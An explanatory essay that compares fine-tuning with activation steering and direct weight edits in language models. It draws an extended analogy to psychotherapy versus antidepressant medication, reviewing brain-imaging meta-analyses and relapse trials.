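# Do fine-tuning and direct editing of representations change language models in the same way?

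## Two ways to change a model, and four tests of sameness

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are usually billions of numbers set by training. Developers often want to change how a finished model behaves, such as by making it flatter users less or answer more briefly. There are two broad ways to do this. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the wanted behavior. Direct editing either applies a calculated change to chosen weights or alters the model's activations while it runs. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token.

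Fine-tuning and direct editing of representations can each produce a model that flatters less. The two resulting models may still differ internally, and they may behave differently when the prompts change or after further training.

### What one layer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token, one running vector passes up through the whole stack. This is the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of these networks, write the work of a layer as two additions:

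$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

The vector $h$ is the stream as it enters the layer. The first term added is attention, which brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The equations leave out some rescaling steps that matter little for the argument.

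Both parts add to the stream without overwriting it. After the last layer, the stream therefore holds the token's original vector plus everything the layers have added, and the model computes the probabilities of the next token from that sum. The two obvious places to intervene are the matrices that produce the additions and the stream itself.

### How each method alters the computation

Fine-tuning changes the matrices. The developer runs the model on an example, measures how improbable it made the desired text, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would make that text more probable. A training run repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, many times. Training turns a matrix $W$ into $W + \Delta W$, so its output for an input $z$ changes from $Wz$ to $Wz + \Delta W z$.

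LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. It freezes $W$ and trains only a small addition, $\Delta W = BA$, where $A$ reduces the input to a few numbers and $B$ expands them again. The rank is how many of these numbers there are, and 8 is a common choice. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) uses a rank-8 LoRA with about 9.2 million trainable numbers on a model with 1.5 billion weights.

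Activation steering leaves the weights alone and adds a fixed vector to the stream while the model runs:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets its strength. When the engineer stops adding the vector, the original model is back.

Written this way, fine-tuning adds $\Delta W z$ and steering adds $\alpha v$, so the methods look more alike than their names suggest. *Why Steering Works* (2026) treats both as ways of adding a change to the model's intermediate vectors. However, $\Delta W z$ varies with the input, while $\alpha v$ does not. The methods also act on different parts of the sum. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that fine-tuning a block changes what the block adds but not the copy of the stream that bypasses it, so the two methods can express different functions.

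A weight edit is a calculated change to chosen weights, made without ordinary training. The simplest one stores a steering vector in a layer's bias, a constant that some layers add to their output. In the layer described above, adding $\alpha v$ to the MLP's bias gives exactly the same outputs as steering after that layer at every token. Many models have no biases (13 of the 18 that Gröger and colleagues examined), so the engineer may have to add one. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) uses the term "activation steering" both for applying the vector at run time and for embedding it in the weights. The embedded version is a weight edit as defined here, and the distinction matters once someone trains the model again.

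### Computing a steering vector

The most common recipe is the difference in means. Run the model on texts that show a behavior and on texts that do not, record the activations at one layer, average each group, and subtract:

$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{behavior present}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{behavior absent})$$

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough for an example. Suppose two formal replies give the activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), and two casual replies give (1, 2) and (3, 4). The formal mean is (5, 2) and the casual mean is (2, 3), so the steering vector toward formality is (3, −1).

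Suppose the model is about to answer a new prompt and its activation is (2, 2). Steering with $\alpha = 1$ moves it to (5, 1), near the formal examples. Steering with $\alpha = 4$ moves it to (14, −2), well outside both groups. The calculation gives only the direction, so engineers usually find the strength by trial.

The opposite operation, projection, uses the same vector to remove the part of an activation that lies along the vector's direction. For the activation (2, 2) and the vector (3, −1), that part is (1.2, −0.4). Removing it leaves (0.8, 2.4), which is at right angles to the formality direction. Applying projection to a weight matrix edits the weights so that the matrix's output has no component along that direction.

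Engineers can also train a steering vector. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of controlling language models, describes a procedure that inserts a vector into the stream, keeps every weight frozen, and uses gradient descent to adjust the vector's entries until the desired responses become more probable. This procedure does not use the activations of contrasting texts. The result is still a fixed vector that the model adds at run time, but it comes from the same kind of process as fine-tuning.

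### Where a change is made and where it comes from

That last case breaks the tidy opposition between training and editing. Two separate choices are in play. A change can sit in the weights or in the activations, and it can come from training on examples or from a direction found by comparing activations. (Both sources use examples. What differs is whether gradient descent fits the change to them, or whether someone averages activations over them and subtracts.)

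*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the remaining combination, writing an extracted direction into the weights. It turns a difference-in-means vector $v$ into small changes to individual attention heads and MLP neurons, each of the form $\Delta W = \lambda\, u k^\top$. The output direction $u$ is $v$ scaled to length one, so the edit can only push along $v$. The input direction $k$ comes from $W^\top v$, which makes the push larger on inputs where the component was already writing along $v$. The size $\lambda$ depends on how well the component's average output lines up with $v$. The edit reinforces components that point the same way as $v$, suppresses those that point the opposite way, and skips those that are only weakly aligned with it. All three terms have closed formulas, so the method needs no training.

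| | From training on examples | From a direction found by comparing activations |
|---|---|---|
| **Change to the weights** | LoRA | The component edits of Sun and colleagues |
| **Change to the activations** | A trained vector at each layer, the "shift adapter" of Gröger and colleagues | Difference-in-means steering |

Most published comparisons set LoRA (top left of this table) against difference-in-means steering (bottom right), which differ in both place and source. When one does better, we can't tell from the experiment whether the place, the source or an interaction between the two is responsible.

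AxBench illustrates the problem. In its steering test, a model must express each of 500 concepts, one at a time, while answering an instruction. A second language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on whether the concept is present, whether the answer fits the instruction and whether it is fluent, then combines the ratings into a score that drops sharply if any is low. Wu and colleagues found average scores of 0.615 for LoRA and 0.239 for difference-in-means steering across two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. Full fine-tuning, which they had the resources to test only on the smaller model and 20 concepts, scored 0.676. A reader could easily conclude from these scores that changing weights works better than changing activations.

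Gröger and colleagues later tested a third combination, trained vectors applied to activations, on the same concepts with the smaller Gemma model. LoRA scored 0.914, the trained vectors 0.867, and the best difference-in-means variant 0.207. (These scores are not directly comparable with the original ones because they come from different instructions and shorter answers.) Moving from weights to activations while still training lowered the score by 0.047. Staying in the activations but replacing the trained vectors with extracted ones lowered it by 0.660, about fourteen times as much. On this benchmark, most of the gap that had seemed to come from changing activations instead of weights came from extracting the vectors instead of training them.

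I would not be safe to carry that ratio elsewhere.

The test covers one small model, and LoRA differs from the trained vectors both in where it is applied and in flexibility, since its additions vary with the input. Trained vectors can also perform poorly. The trained steering vector in Wu and colleagues' table averaged 0.026, the worst score there. They added it at a single layer, whereas Gröger and colleagues used every layer, but neither paper isolates the cause of the different results.

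Other diagonal comparisons give the opposite result. In *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), steering clearly beat LoRA on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, regardless of the number of examples. However, LoRA changed only two of the matrices inside attention, and the paper states that the test was not meant as a full comparison with fine-tuning. Both place and source varied here too.

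Some methods fall into more than one cell. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes models trained on number sequences that a steered model generated. These models learned a direction that aligned with the original steering vector, so the training data had carried the vector into their weights.

### Four tests of sameness

"The same change" can mean several things, and it helps to separate four of them:

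1. Behavior: the two changed models respond alike on the same prompts.
2. Internal shift: the changed model's activations minus the original model's, on the same text, come out alike for both methods.
3. Spread: the two changes carry over equally far to new situations, wanted or not.
4. Durability and side effects: as much of each change remains after the intervention stops or after further training, and each does the same damage to other abilities.

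Researchers usually compare internal shifts by their lengths and by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the shifts point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They may also use a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a property such as truth from activations. Probes provide weaker evidence because the model may not use a property that a probe can detect.

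Matching behavior is the easiest of these to check, but it doesn't settle the others, because many different activations lead to the same next word. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) give an example in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They trained a model to follow a puzzle in which a sequence of moves updates a hidden state, then found a small set of directions in the stream that held part of this state. Editing the activation along those directions made the model continue from the altered state in 80% of cases. A steering vector built by a standard method produced the target next state in 64% of held-out cases. Yet the median cosine between the two edits was only 0.254, and the steering change was more than twice as large.

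The same authors then tested two ordinary tasks, changing verbs to the past tense and translating English into Spanish. The steering vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the change in the model's activations when its prompt properly demonstrated the task. The vectors did almost nothing when scaled down to that length. Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, and they compared direct edits with each other or with the model's natural activity, not with fine-tuning. But if two direct edits can produce similar answers while differing this much internally, similar answers from a fine-tuned and a steered model are weak evidence that the two models work the same way internally.

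Two methods can produce the same behavior and the same internal shifts on every test prompt and still differ in spread. The steering vector from the earlier example adds (3, −1) to every activation. A rank-1 LoRA with $A = (0.5, 0)$ and $B = (3, -1)$, reading the same two-number activation, instead adds $B$ multiplied by half the activation's first number. It adds (3, −1) on (2, 2), nothing on (0, 4), and (9, −3) on (6, 2). The two methods would look identical on a test set whose activations all began with 2. Something similar happens in real models. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), steering vectors extracted from a LoRA matched it when placed in early layers, but varied more and generalized worse.

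The vector stored in a bias is the clearest example of a difference in durability. It gives the same outputs as run-time steering on every prompt, familiar or new, so it passes the first three tests. But it is included in every copy of the weights, it stays in effect without anyone applying it at run time, and later training can alter it. Side effects can also differ when the main effects are nearly the same. In the AxBench comparison by Gröger and colleagues, the trained vectors and LoRA scored about equally for putting the concept into their answers (0.97 and 0.98 out of 2), but the vectors' answers were less relevant to the instruction (1.49 against 1.58).

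### Reversibility and locality

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, argue that steering is a way of adapting a model, like fine-tuning and prompting. They grade such methods on eight criteria: reliability, generalization, specificity, compute efficiency, data efficiency, composability, usability and reversibility. Two of these criteria are directly relevant to the later tests.

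Reversibility is the extent to which someone can undo or adjust a change without lasting effects on the model. Full fine-tuning fails this test in their grading, while steering passes. LoRA also passes, although it changes weights, because its small addition can stay in a separate file. Reversibility therefore does not depend only on whether a method changes weights or activations. The failing grade for full fine-tuning seems a little harsh, since anyone who kept a copy of the original weights can load it. However, that person cannot easily remove one learned behavior and keep the others from the same training run.

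A change can be both reversible and durable. For example, a LoRA can be easy to remove and still survive a good deal of further training if left in place.

Ostermann and colleagues mostly call locality "specificity", meaning that a change should affect the intended behavior and have little effect on others. They grade steering as specific, full fine-tuning as not specific, and LoRA as mixed, and they describe these grades, which summarize earlier studies, as indicative. Specificity is different from being local in the network. A vector added at a single layer is local in the network, but every later layer reads the altered stream, and Ostermann and colleagues list side effects on unrelated behavior among the open problems of steering.

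### Why compare with psychiatry

Psychiatrists have faced a similar problem for decades. Depression may improve with psychotherapy or medication, and two patients with the same score on a symptom scale may still differ in what changed in the brain, how they fare once treatment ends, and what else the treatment did to them. Researchers have had to study each of these separately, so their work is a useful guide for comparing fine-tuned and edited networks.

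Therapy roughly corresponds to training, since both work through experience and should have effects that last after the sessions end. A drug the patient is currently taking corresponds to steering that is switched on. The analogy is loose because a brain keeps learning and adjusting during a course of medication, whereas a steered model's weights stay frozen. Also, a permanent weight edit has no counterpart in medication. Like a drug, it involves no learning, but it can't be stopped the way a patient stops taking a drug.

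## What therapy and medication do to the brain

Cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) teaches patients to notice the thoughts that come with distress, question them and test them against what happens. Antidepressants change the supply of chemical messengers between brain cells. The most widely prescribed class, the SSRIs (selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors), leaves more serotonin available.

Cognitive therapy and medication treat depression about equally well in the short term. *Cognitive therapy versus medication for depression* (DeRubeis, Siegle and Hollon, 2008) describes a trial with 240 patients in which 58% of the therapy group and 58% of the medication group had responded after 16 weeks. Negative thinking and bodily symptoms such as poor sleep also improved at similar rates in both groups. Because the treatments affect symptoms so similarly, researchers have turned to brain scans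 to look for differences.

### Top-down and bottom-up

The leading theory is that therapy and medication affect the same brain system but start in different parts of it. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, supports attention, planning and deliberate control of emotion. The limbic regions, deeper in the brain, include the amygdala, which generates quick emotional reactions, and the hippocampus, which is important for memory. According to the theory, therapy strengthens prefrontal control, which then calms the limbic regions (top-down). Medication calms the limbic regions directly, and the prefrontal cortex recovers as a result (bottom-up).

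Psychologists proposed this before they had much imaging evidence for it. Goldapple, Segal and colleagues (2004) provided some in *Modulation of Cortical-Limbic Pathways in Major Depression*. They used PET, which follows a radioactive tracer, to measure how much glucose each brain region consumed while patients rested with their eyes closed. They scanned 14 depressed patients before and after a course of CBT, then compared the changes with those in 13 men from an earlier study who had responded to the SSRI paroxetine.

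After CBT, metabolism fell across much of the frontal cortex and rose in the hippocampus. After paroxetine, it rose in parts of the prefrontal cortex and fell in the hippocampus and in the subgenual cingulate, a region linked to low mood. Only one area, low on the side of the frontal lobe, changed in the same direction in both groups.

However, the groups differed in more than their treatment. Patients were not randomly assigned, the paroxetine group was all male, and CBT lasted 26 weeks on average, compared with six for paroxetine. "Opposite changes in the same region" also slightly overstates the result, because most of the dorsolateral prefrontal decrease after CBT was in the right hemisphere, while the increase after paroxetine was in the left.

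The fall in prefrontal metabolism seems to conflict with the idea that therapy strengthens prefrontal control. DeRubeis and colleagues suggested that therapy might lower the region's resting activity, leaving it more room to respond when needed, but noted that nobody had tested this. Scans of nine patients during tasks provided some evidence. After CBT, the amygdala responded less to negative words, and dorsolateral prefrontal activity during a number-sorting task rose nearly to the level of healthy people. But those scans had no medication group. If the theory is compatible with both a rise and a fall in prefrontal activity, a scan showing either one supports it only weakly.

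### How a meta-analysis combines scans

Single imaging studies are small and often disagree, so several groups have pooled them. These groups rarely have the full scans, because a typical paper reports only the coordinates where each significant change peaked. They therefore use coordinate-based meta-analysis, which tests whether the peaks from different papers cluster in the same places.

The most common method is activation likelihood estimation, or ALE. ("Activation" here means brain activity, not the vectors inside a language model.) Saberi, Ebneabbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Convergent functional effects of antidepressants in major depressive disorder*, set out the steps. The analyst first replaces each peak with a small three-dimensional cloud of probability, because the true location is uncertain. Larger studies get tighter clouds. Merging the clouds from study $i$ gives a value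 $M_i$ for every voxel, the small cube that is the unit of a brain scan. The analyst then combines the studies:

$$\mathrm{ALE} = 1 - \prod_i (1 - M_i)$$

This score is the probability that at least one study's peak really belongs in that voxel. If three studies give a voxel the values 0.02, 0.01 and 0, its score is 1 − (0.98 × 0.99 × 1), or about 0.03. Finally, the analyst scatters the same number of peaks at random many times and keeps only the clusters that random scatter would seldom produce. Because a brain contains so many voxels, some will pass any fixed threshold by chance. A "corrected" threshold, unlike an "uncorrected" one, allows for this.

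ALE measures how well studies agree on where changes occur, not how large the changes are. Studies that found no significant change have no coordinates to contribute.

### Three meta-analyses

*Neural effects of antidepressant medication and psychological treatments* (Nord, Barrett and colleagues, 2021) used ALE to test directly whether the two kinds of treatment have overlapping effects on the brain. The comparison rests on 619 patients with depression, anxiety or related disorders: 343 in 24 medication studies and 276 in 17 therapy studies. The other 3,587 of the paper's 4,206 participants come from experiments that mapped ordinary emotional processing and involved no treatment.

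No region showed overlapping effects of therapy and medication, even at an uncorrected threshold. Medication studies pointed more to the amygdala on both sides of the brain, while therapy studies pointed more to the medial prefrontal cortex, near the midline. This pattern matches the theory's prediction, although the evidence for the left amygdala only just reached significance (p = 0.048).

An earlier analysis had more mixed results. In *Neural Correlates of Outcome of the Psychotherapy Compared to Antidepressant Therapy*, Kalsi, Altavilla and colleagues (2017) pooled 296 therapy patients and 250 medication patients with anxiety or depression. Their method estimates the size of each change and whether activity rose or fell. Activity fell after both treatments in several regions, including the anterior cingulate, the right insula and parts of the frontal cortex. In the right paracingulate,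 a strip on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, activity rose after therapy and fell after medication.

Contrary to the theory, amygdala activity fell after therapy but did not change significantly in the medication studies. This is roughly the reverse of what Nord and colleagues later found, although the direct comparison between treatments did not identify the amygdala as a region where they differed.

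Most of the therapy patients in the 2017 analysis did an emotional task in the scanner, while most of the medication patients rested. Kalsi and colleagues repeated the comparison with resting scans alone and still found the paracingulate difference. Their analysis still has a smaller flaw, because it includes both Goldapple's 13 paroxetine patients and the 2001 study they came from. The same men therefore seem to be counted twice in the medication analysis, which can make results from one study look like agreement between two.

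The newest of the three, *Prefrontal-limbic circuit modulation in anxiety disorders* (Qiu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), covers panic disorder, social anxiety and specific phobias. Its ALE analysis includes 27 studies with 561 patients, all scanned during tasks. After therapy, activity fell in three left frontal areas and in the right caudate, which is part of the striatum, a region involved in habits. After medication, it fell only in the right uncus, a limbic area next to the amygdala.

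That single medication cluster measured 256 cubic millimeters, barely above the analysis's minimum of 250. It came from only seven studies, with 5 to 47 patients each. Nord and colleagues put the minimum for a reliable ALE analysis at about 17 to 20 studies, and Saberi and colleagues declined to run one on fewer than 12. The statistical threshold was also not corrected for multiple comparisons. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and did not formally compare the two treatments, so the contrast between a frontal pattern and a limbic one rests on viewing two separate maps side by side.

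The map of therapy's effects on the brain is not very stable either. When Qiu and colleagues kept only the CBT studies, they found increases in activity as well as decreases, and the phobia studies by themselves showed only increases. *Activation Likelihood Estimation Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (2025), which covers depression as well as anxiety, reports that CBT raised activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the prefrontal cortex above the eyes. It interprets this rise as top-down regulation, while Qiu and colleagues interpret their prefrontal decreases as a sign that patients needed less effortful control.

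### Why missing overlap proves little

Two treatments could share a mechanism and still show no overlap in a meta-analysis. The best evidence for this comes from Saberi and colleagues, who pooled 36 imaging studies of antidepressants in depression and found no region where the reported effects converged. If results can fail to converge even among antidepressant studies, a difference in mechanism isn't needed to explain why they don't overlap with results from therapy studies.

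Their stricter selection of studies may explain why the amygdala didn't appear. They excluded studies that had searched only chosen regions, because such studies can detect changes only in those regions. Researchers who accept the theory will tend to search limbic regions for the effects of drugs and frontal regions for the effects of therapy, so pooling their studies could produce the pattern the theory predicts just because of where they searched. Kalsi and colleagues included some studies limited to frontal and limbic regions, which they list as a limitation.

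Saberi and colleagues found only one cluster, in a subgroup analysis of increases after treatment. It was in the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, where we would not expect it if medication acted only on the limbic system.

Differences in how researchers ran the studies can also look like differences between treatments. In the data that Nord and colleagues used, the median gap between scans was 56 days for medication and 84 for therapy. They also pooled different drugs, and the amygdala finding may be specific to SSRIs.

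### Two ways into one network

Even perfect scans could show separate peaks for treatments that act on a single circuit. Take an invented one with two parts, amygdala activity $a$ and prefrontal activity $p$, each of which inhibits the other:

$$a = s - \tfrac{1}{2}p, \qquad p = c - \tfrac{1}{2}a$$

Here $s$ is the outside drive to the amygdala and $c$ is the drive to the prefrontal cortex. With $s = 10$ and $c = 8$, the circuit settles at $a = 8$ and $p = 4$, which can stand for depression. If therapy raises $c$ by 3, amygdala activity falls by 2 and prefrontal activity rises by 4. If a drug instead lowers $s$ by 3, amygdala activity falls by 4 and prefrontal activity rises by 2.

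Therapy and the drug have both changed the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala in the same direction. But if the scanner can detect only changes of 3 or more, researchers will report a prefrontal effect for therapy, an amygdala effect for the drug, and no overlap.

DeRubeis and colleagues proposed a model of this general form and expected the two treatments to end in similar states, with a less active amygdala and restored prefrontal function. Goldapple and colleagues proposed a larger circuit, in which therapy acts first on the medial frontal and cingulate cortex, and paroxetine acts first on the brainstem and limbic regions. In their model, patients recover when either treatment changes the pathways between the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus.

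There is limited evidence that therapy and medication affect a common network. Nord and colleagues used their 3,587 untreated participants to map the regions that respond to emotional material, and both treatments' clusters overlapped with that map. The overlap was more than 1,600 cubic millimeters on each side of the brain for medication, but only 112 cubic millimeters for therapy. The map draws on 216 experiments and spans both frontal and limbic areas, so a treatment's clusters could easily overlap with it.

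Saberi and colleagues used a more direct method. For each reported peak, they used resting scans from about 1,000 healthy adults to find the other regions whose activity normally fluctuates with it. They averaged these connection maps across studies and compared the result with maps from randomly placed peaks. The antidepressant effects had not converged on any region, but they did converge on a network, most clearly in frontal and parietal areas, so scattered peaks can evidently belong to one circuit. But the analysis covered only antidepressants, so it doesn't show whether the effects of therapy fall in the same circuit.

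### Opposite changes

Opposite changes in the same brain region are better evidence that therapy and medication work through different mechanisms than a failure to find overlap is. Weak detection can hide an overlap, but it is unlikely to make activity appear to rise after one treatment and fall after the other. The invented circuit can't produce that pattern either, because both treatments change activity in each region in the same direction.

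Goldapple's hippocampal result and the paracingulate result are of this kind. PReDICT has provided more evidence than any other single trial. It randomly assigned adults who had never been treated for depression to 12 weeks of CBT or one of two antidepressants. *Shared and Unique Changes in Brain Connectivity Among Depressed Patients After Remission* (2023) covers the 131 patients who finished treatment with usable scans. Nineteen of the 40 CBT patients and 45 of the 91 medication patients reached remission, meaning they had few remaining symptoms. The investigators measured functional connectivity, or how closely activity in two brain regions rises and falls together, while patients rested.

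Patients who remitted on either treatment shared one significant change, a weaker link between the motor cortex and the subcallosal cingulate, a hub for mood. Most other changes depended on the treatment, with links tending to strengthen after CBT and weaken after medication. The clearest example was the link between the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and a parietal region involved in attention, which strengthened with CBT and weakened with medication.

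Comparing only patients who remitted gives up part of the benefit of randomization, because the people who get well on CBT may differ from those who get well on a drug. In PReDICT, the prefrontal–parietal link was weaker before treatment in patients who later remitted on CBT than in those who later remitted on medication. By the second scan, the CBT group had the stronger link. If the low initial readings had been partly chance, that would have brought the groups closer together, but it wouldn't have reversed their order. So starting differences alone don't explain the result very well.

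Other randomized evidence is limited and conflicting. Nord and colleagues cite a trial that assigned 55 people with anxiety or depression to CBT or an SSRI and found only changes common to both treatments, in the limbic system. *Disentangling the Neural Basis of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Psychiatric Disorders* (Chalah and Ayache, 2018) identified 17 imaging studies of CBT for depression, only one of which randomly assigned patients to CBT or medication.

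### Mechanism or recovery?

A person who is no longer depressed sleeps better, worries less and reacts differently to unpleasant pictures shown during a brain scan. These changes affect brain activity regardless of what caused the recovery. A scan after treatment therefore combines the effects of the treatment with the effects of recovery.

Placebo groups help to separate a drug's effects from the changes that come with feeling better. *Revisiting the SSRI vs. placebo debate in the treatment of social anxiety* (2025) describes an analysis by Faria and colleagues of 72 patients from three double-blind trials. Patients gave a speech in the scanner before and after six to eight weeks on an SSRI or a placebo. Amygdala activity fell in the patients who improved, by about as much on placebo as on the drug. A sample of 72 could miss a modest difference. Still, the theory is that medication acts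 directly on the amygdala, and here the change was more closely associated with feeling less anxious than with taking an SSRI.

Goldapple and colleagues mention a similar result for depression, in which brain changes after a placebo overlapped with those after fluoxetine, another SSRI. Their own data are ambiguous in the same way. When they adjusted for symptom scores, the before-and-after changes disappeared in both groups. They took this as evidence that the changes reflected response to treatment and not just the passage of time, but we would also expect this result if recovery had caused the changes.

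If two groups recover equally but their brains change in opposite directions, recovery can't fully explain the changes. But a change specific to one treatment may have nothing to do with why that treatment works. PReDICT patients on medication were still taking it at the second scan, so some of their brain changes could be drug effects that don't improve mood. PReDICT had no placebo group to check this against.

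The trial found mixed evidence that brain changes were related to improvement. Across all 131 patients, change in the prefrontal connection to the lower parietal region was not correlated with improvement in symptoms. In the CBT group, a stronger prefrontal connection to a neighboring parietal region was correlated with greater improvement, but either could have caused the other.

DeRubeis and colleagues pointed out that the same brain change can cause improvement under one treatment and result from it under the other. If their theory is right, medication starts to work by calming the amygdala, while in therapy the amygdala calms later, after prefrontal control has improved. Scans before and after treatment would look the same in both cases. The researchers recommended measuring repeatedly during treatment to see which change comes first, and scanning again months or years after recovery.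 They also argued that even if both treatments ended a depressive episode in the same way, the lower relapse rate after CBT would have to come from some change that medication does not produce.

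## What lasts after therapy or medication stops

To find out whether therapy keeps protecting people after it ends, researchers have to follow the patients for months or years. They also need two comparison groups, one that stops medication and one that stays on it. *Prevention of Relapse Following Cognitive Therapy vs Medications* (Hollon, DeRubeis and colleagues, 2005) included all three groups. It extended the 240-patient trial in which cognitive therapy and medication had worked equally well in the short term.

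### Stopping both treatments

The patients all had moderate to severe depression. The investigators had randomly assigned 60 of them to cognitive therapy, 120 to medication (usually the SSRI paroxetine), and 60 to a placebo for eight weeks. The placebo group was not part of the follow-up. After 16 weeks, 35 therapy patients and 69 medication patients had improved enough to count as responders. These 104 people entered a year-long second phase.

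The therapy patients stopped treatment, apart from up to three booster sessions. The investigators randomly assigned half the medication patients to stay on their drugs and the other half to switch to identical-looking placebo pills over four to six weeks. Neither the patients nor their psychiatrists knew who had switched. A relapse meant at least two weeks of symptoms above a set score on a standard depression scale, or two weeks of full major depression.

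| Group | Patients | Relapsed within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy, then stopped | 35 | 30.8% |
| Medication, continued | 34 | 47.2% |
| Medication, then placebo | 35 | 76.2% |

The percentages are estimates that allow for dropouts and for some differences between the groups.

Therapy patients relapsed far less often than patients who switched to placebo (p = 0.004). They also relapsed less often than patients still taking medication, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.20), and the groups were too small to show that the two treatments are equally good. The benefit of staying on medication was also uncertain (p = 0.08) until the researchers excluded four relapses in patients who had been skipping pills. That benefit is clearer in larger studies. *Relapse and its modifiers in major depressive disorder after antidepressant discontinuation* (Kishi, Sakuma and colleagues,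 2022) cites a meta-analysis of 40 placebo-controlled trials with 8,890 people, in which those who stayed on antidepressants relapsed significantly less.

Hollon and colleagues acknowledge that no one would recommend stopping an antidepressant after only four months, so the trial's second year was a fairer test of medication. The 40 patients who had stayed well then stopped all treatment, including booster sessions. Over the next 12 months, 5 of the 20 former therapy patients had a new episode, compared with 7 of the 14 who had just stopped medication after about 16 months. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were small.

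Hollon and colleagues were unsure how therapy produces a lasting effect. Their impression was that patients apply its techniques deliberately at first and later out of habit, and that their underlying beliefs change along the way. If so, the protection comes from something the patient has learned.

### Other trials and reviews

Dobson, Hollon and colleagues repeated the design in *Randomized Trial of Behavioral Activation, Cognitive Therapy, and Antidepressant Medication* and added behavioral activation, a therapy that helps patients return to rewarding activities. According to *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants*, 55% to 65% of remitted patients who had finished either therapy or were still taking paroxetine stayed well for a year, compared with 40% of those switched to placebo. The pattern matches the 2005 trial, but the gap between therapy and placebo is 15 to 25 percentage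 points instead of 45.

*Enduring effects of psychotherapy, antidepressants and their combination for depression* (Voderholzer, Barton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 19 randomized trials, with 1,154 participants in total, that followed patients for at least a year after treatment ended. The trial by Hollon and colleagues was not among them. The risk of relapse or a new episode after therapy was 0.58 times the risk after medication (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.89). At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 patients relapsed after medication, 29 would relapse after therapy. Combined treatment also did better than medication alone, with a ratio of 0.60. The paper gives two different confidence intervals for this figure, both entirely below 1. Therapy alone and combined treatment did not differ clearly.

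Only two of the nine trials that compared therapy with medication found a significant advantage for therapy, so the pooled result depends on combining many small differences. Voderholzer and colleagues had some concern about bias in every trial. Patients were also free to seek more treatment during follow-up, which could have hidden or exaggerated a difference.

Another option for people already taking an antidepressant is to replace it with therapy. *The effect of CBT and its modifications for relapse prevention* found that mindfulness-based cognitive therapy, which adds meditation to cognitive therapy, did somewhat better than staying on medication. The hazard ratio was 0.76, meaning the rate of relapse at any given time was about a quarter lower.

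The newest analysis of how to stop medication, a network meta-analysis in *Lancet Psychiatry*, covers 76 trials and 17,379 people who had recovered from depression or anxiety. A network meta-analysis can compare two strategies that no trial tested against each other, if trials tested both against a third. People who stayed on the drug had 0.51 times the relapse risk of people who stopped abruptly, and people who tapered over more than four weeks with psychological support had 0.52 times the risk. People who tapered slowly without support had 0.81 times the risk, but that difference could be due to chance.

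In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and network meta-analysis of antidepressant deprescribing strategies*, the psychiatrist Christiaan Vinkers called the review the most comprehensive to date. But its evidence on therapy is limited. According to commentary from Science Media Centre Spain, only 5% of participants had psychological support, they always knew they were getting it, and some conclusions rest on indirect comparisons. The confidence intervals for slow tapering with support (0.38 to 0.72) and without it (0.56 to 1.18) also overlap, so it's uncertain how much the support adds. In PhilSTAR Life, Jonathan Henssler of the Charité hospital in Berlin warned that some risk of relapse remains even with a very slow taper.

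### Did the treatments help different people?

The follow-up by Hollon and colleagues included only patients who had responded to treatment, so it lost part of the benefit of random assignment, as did PReDICT's comparison of remitted patients. If therapy mainly helps patients who were unlikely to relapse anyway, those who responded to it will relapse less often afterward even if therapy gives no lasting protection. In the follow-up year, only the comparison between continued medication and placebo was fully randomized.

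Hollon, whose own trials supply much of the evidence for a lasting effect, takes this objection seriously in *Is Cognitive Therapy Enduring or Antidepressant Medications Iatrogenic?* (2020). About half the patients in the 240-patient trial had a personality disorder, a long-standing pattern of thinking and behavior that disrupts relationships and daily life. Patients without one were about 20% more likely to respond to therapy than to medication. Patients with one showed the reverse and were also the most likely to relapse when medication stopped. None of the other trials that found a lasting effect assessed patients for personality disorders, so Hollon considers the objection unresolved.

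A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose each treatment has 100 patients, half of them with a personality disorder, and "20%" is read generously as 20 percentage points. Suppose therapy helps 35 of the 50 patients without the disorder and 25 of the 50 with it, while medication helps 25 and 35 respectively, so each treatment has 60 responders. If 30% of the responders without the disorder and 70% of those with it relapse after either treatment stops, the relapse rates are 47% after therapy and 53% after medication, even though neither treatment has any lasting effect.

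That gap is about 7 points. Even if everyone with the disorder relapsed and nobody without it did, the gap would be only 17 points, compared with 45 in the trial. So personality disorders alone probably don't account for the result. Responders could still differ in ways that nobody measured. Hollon and colleagues checked 29 characteristics and adjusted for the few that might matter, which made little difference to the therapy comparisons.

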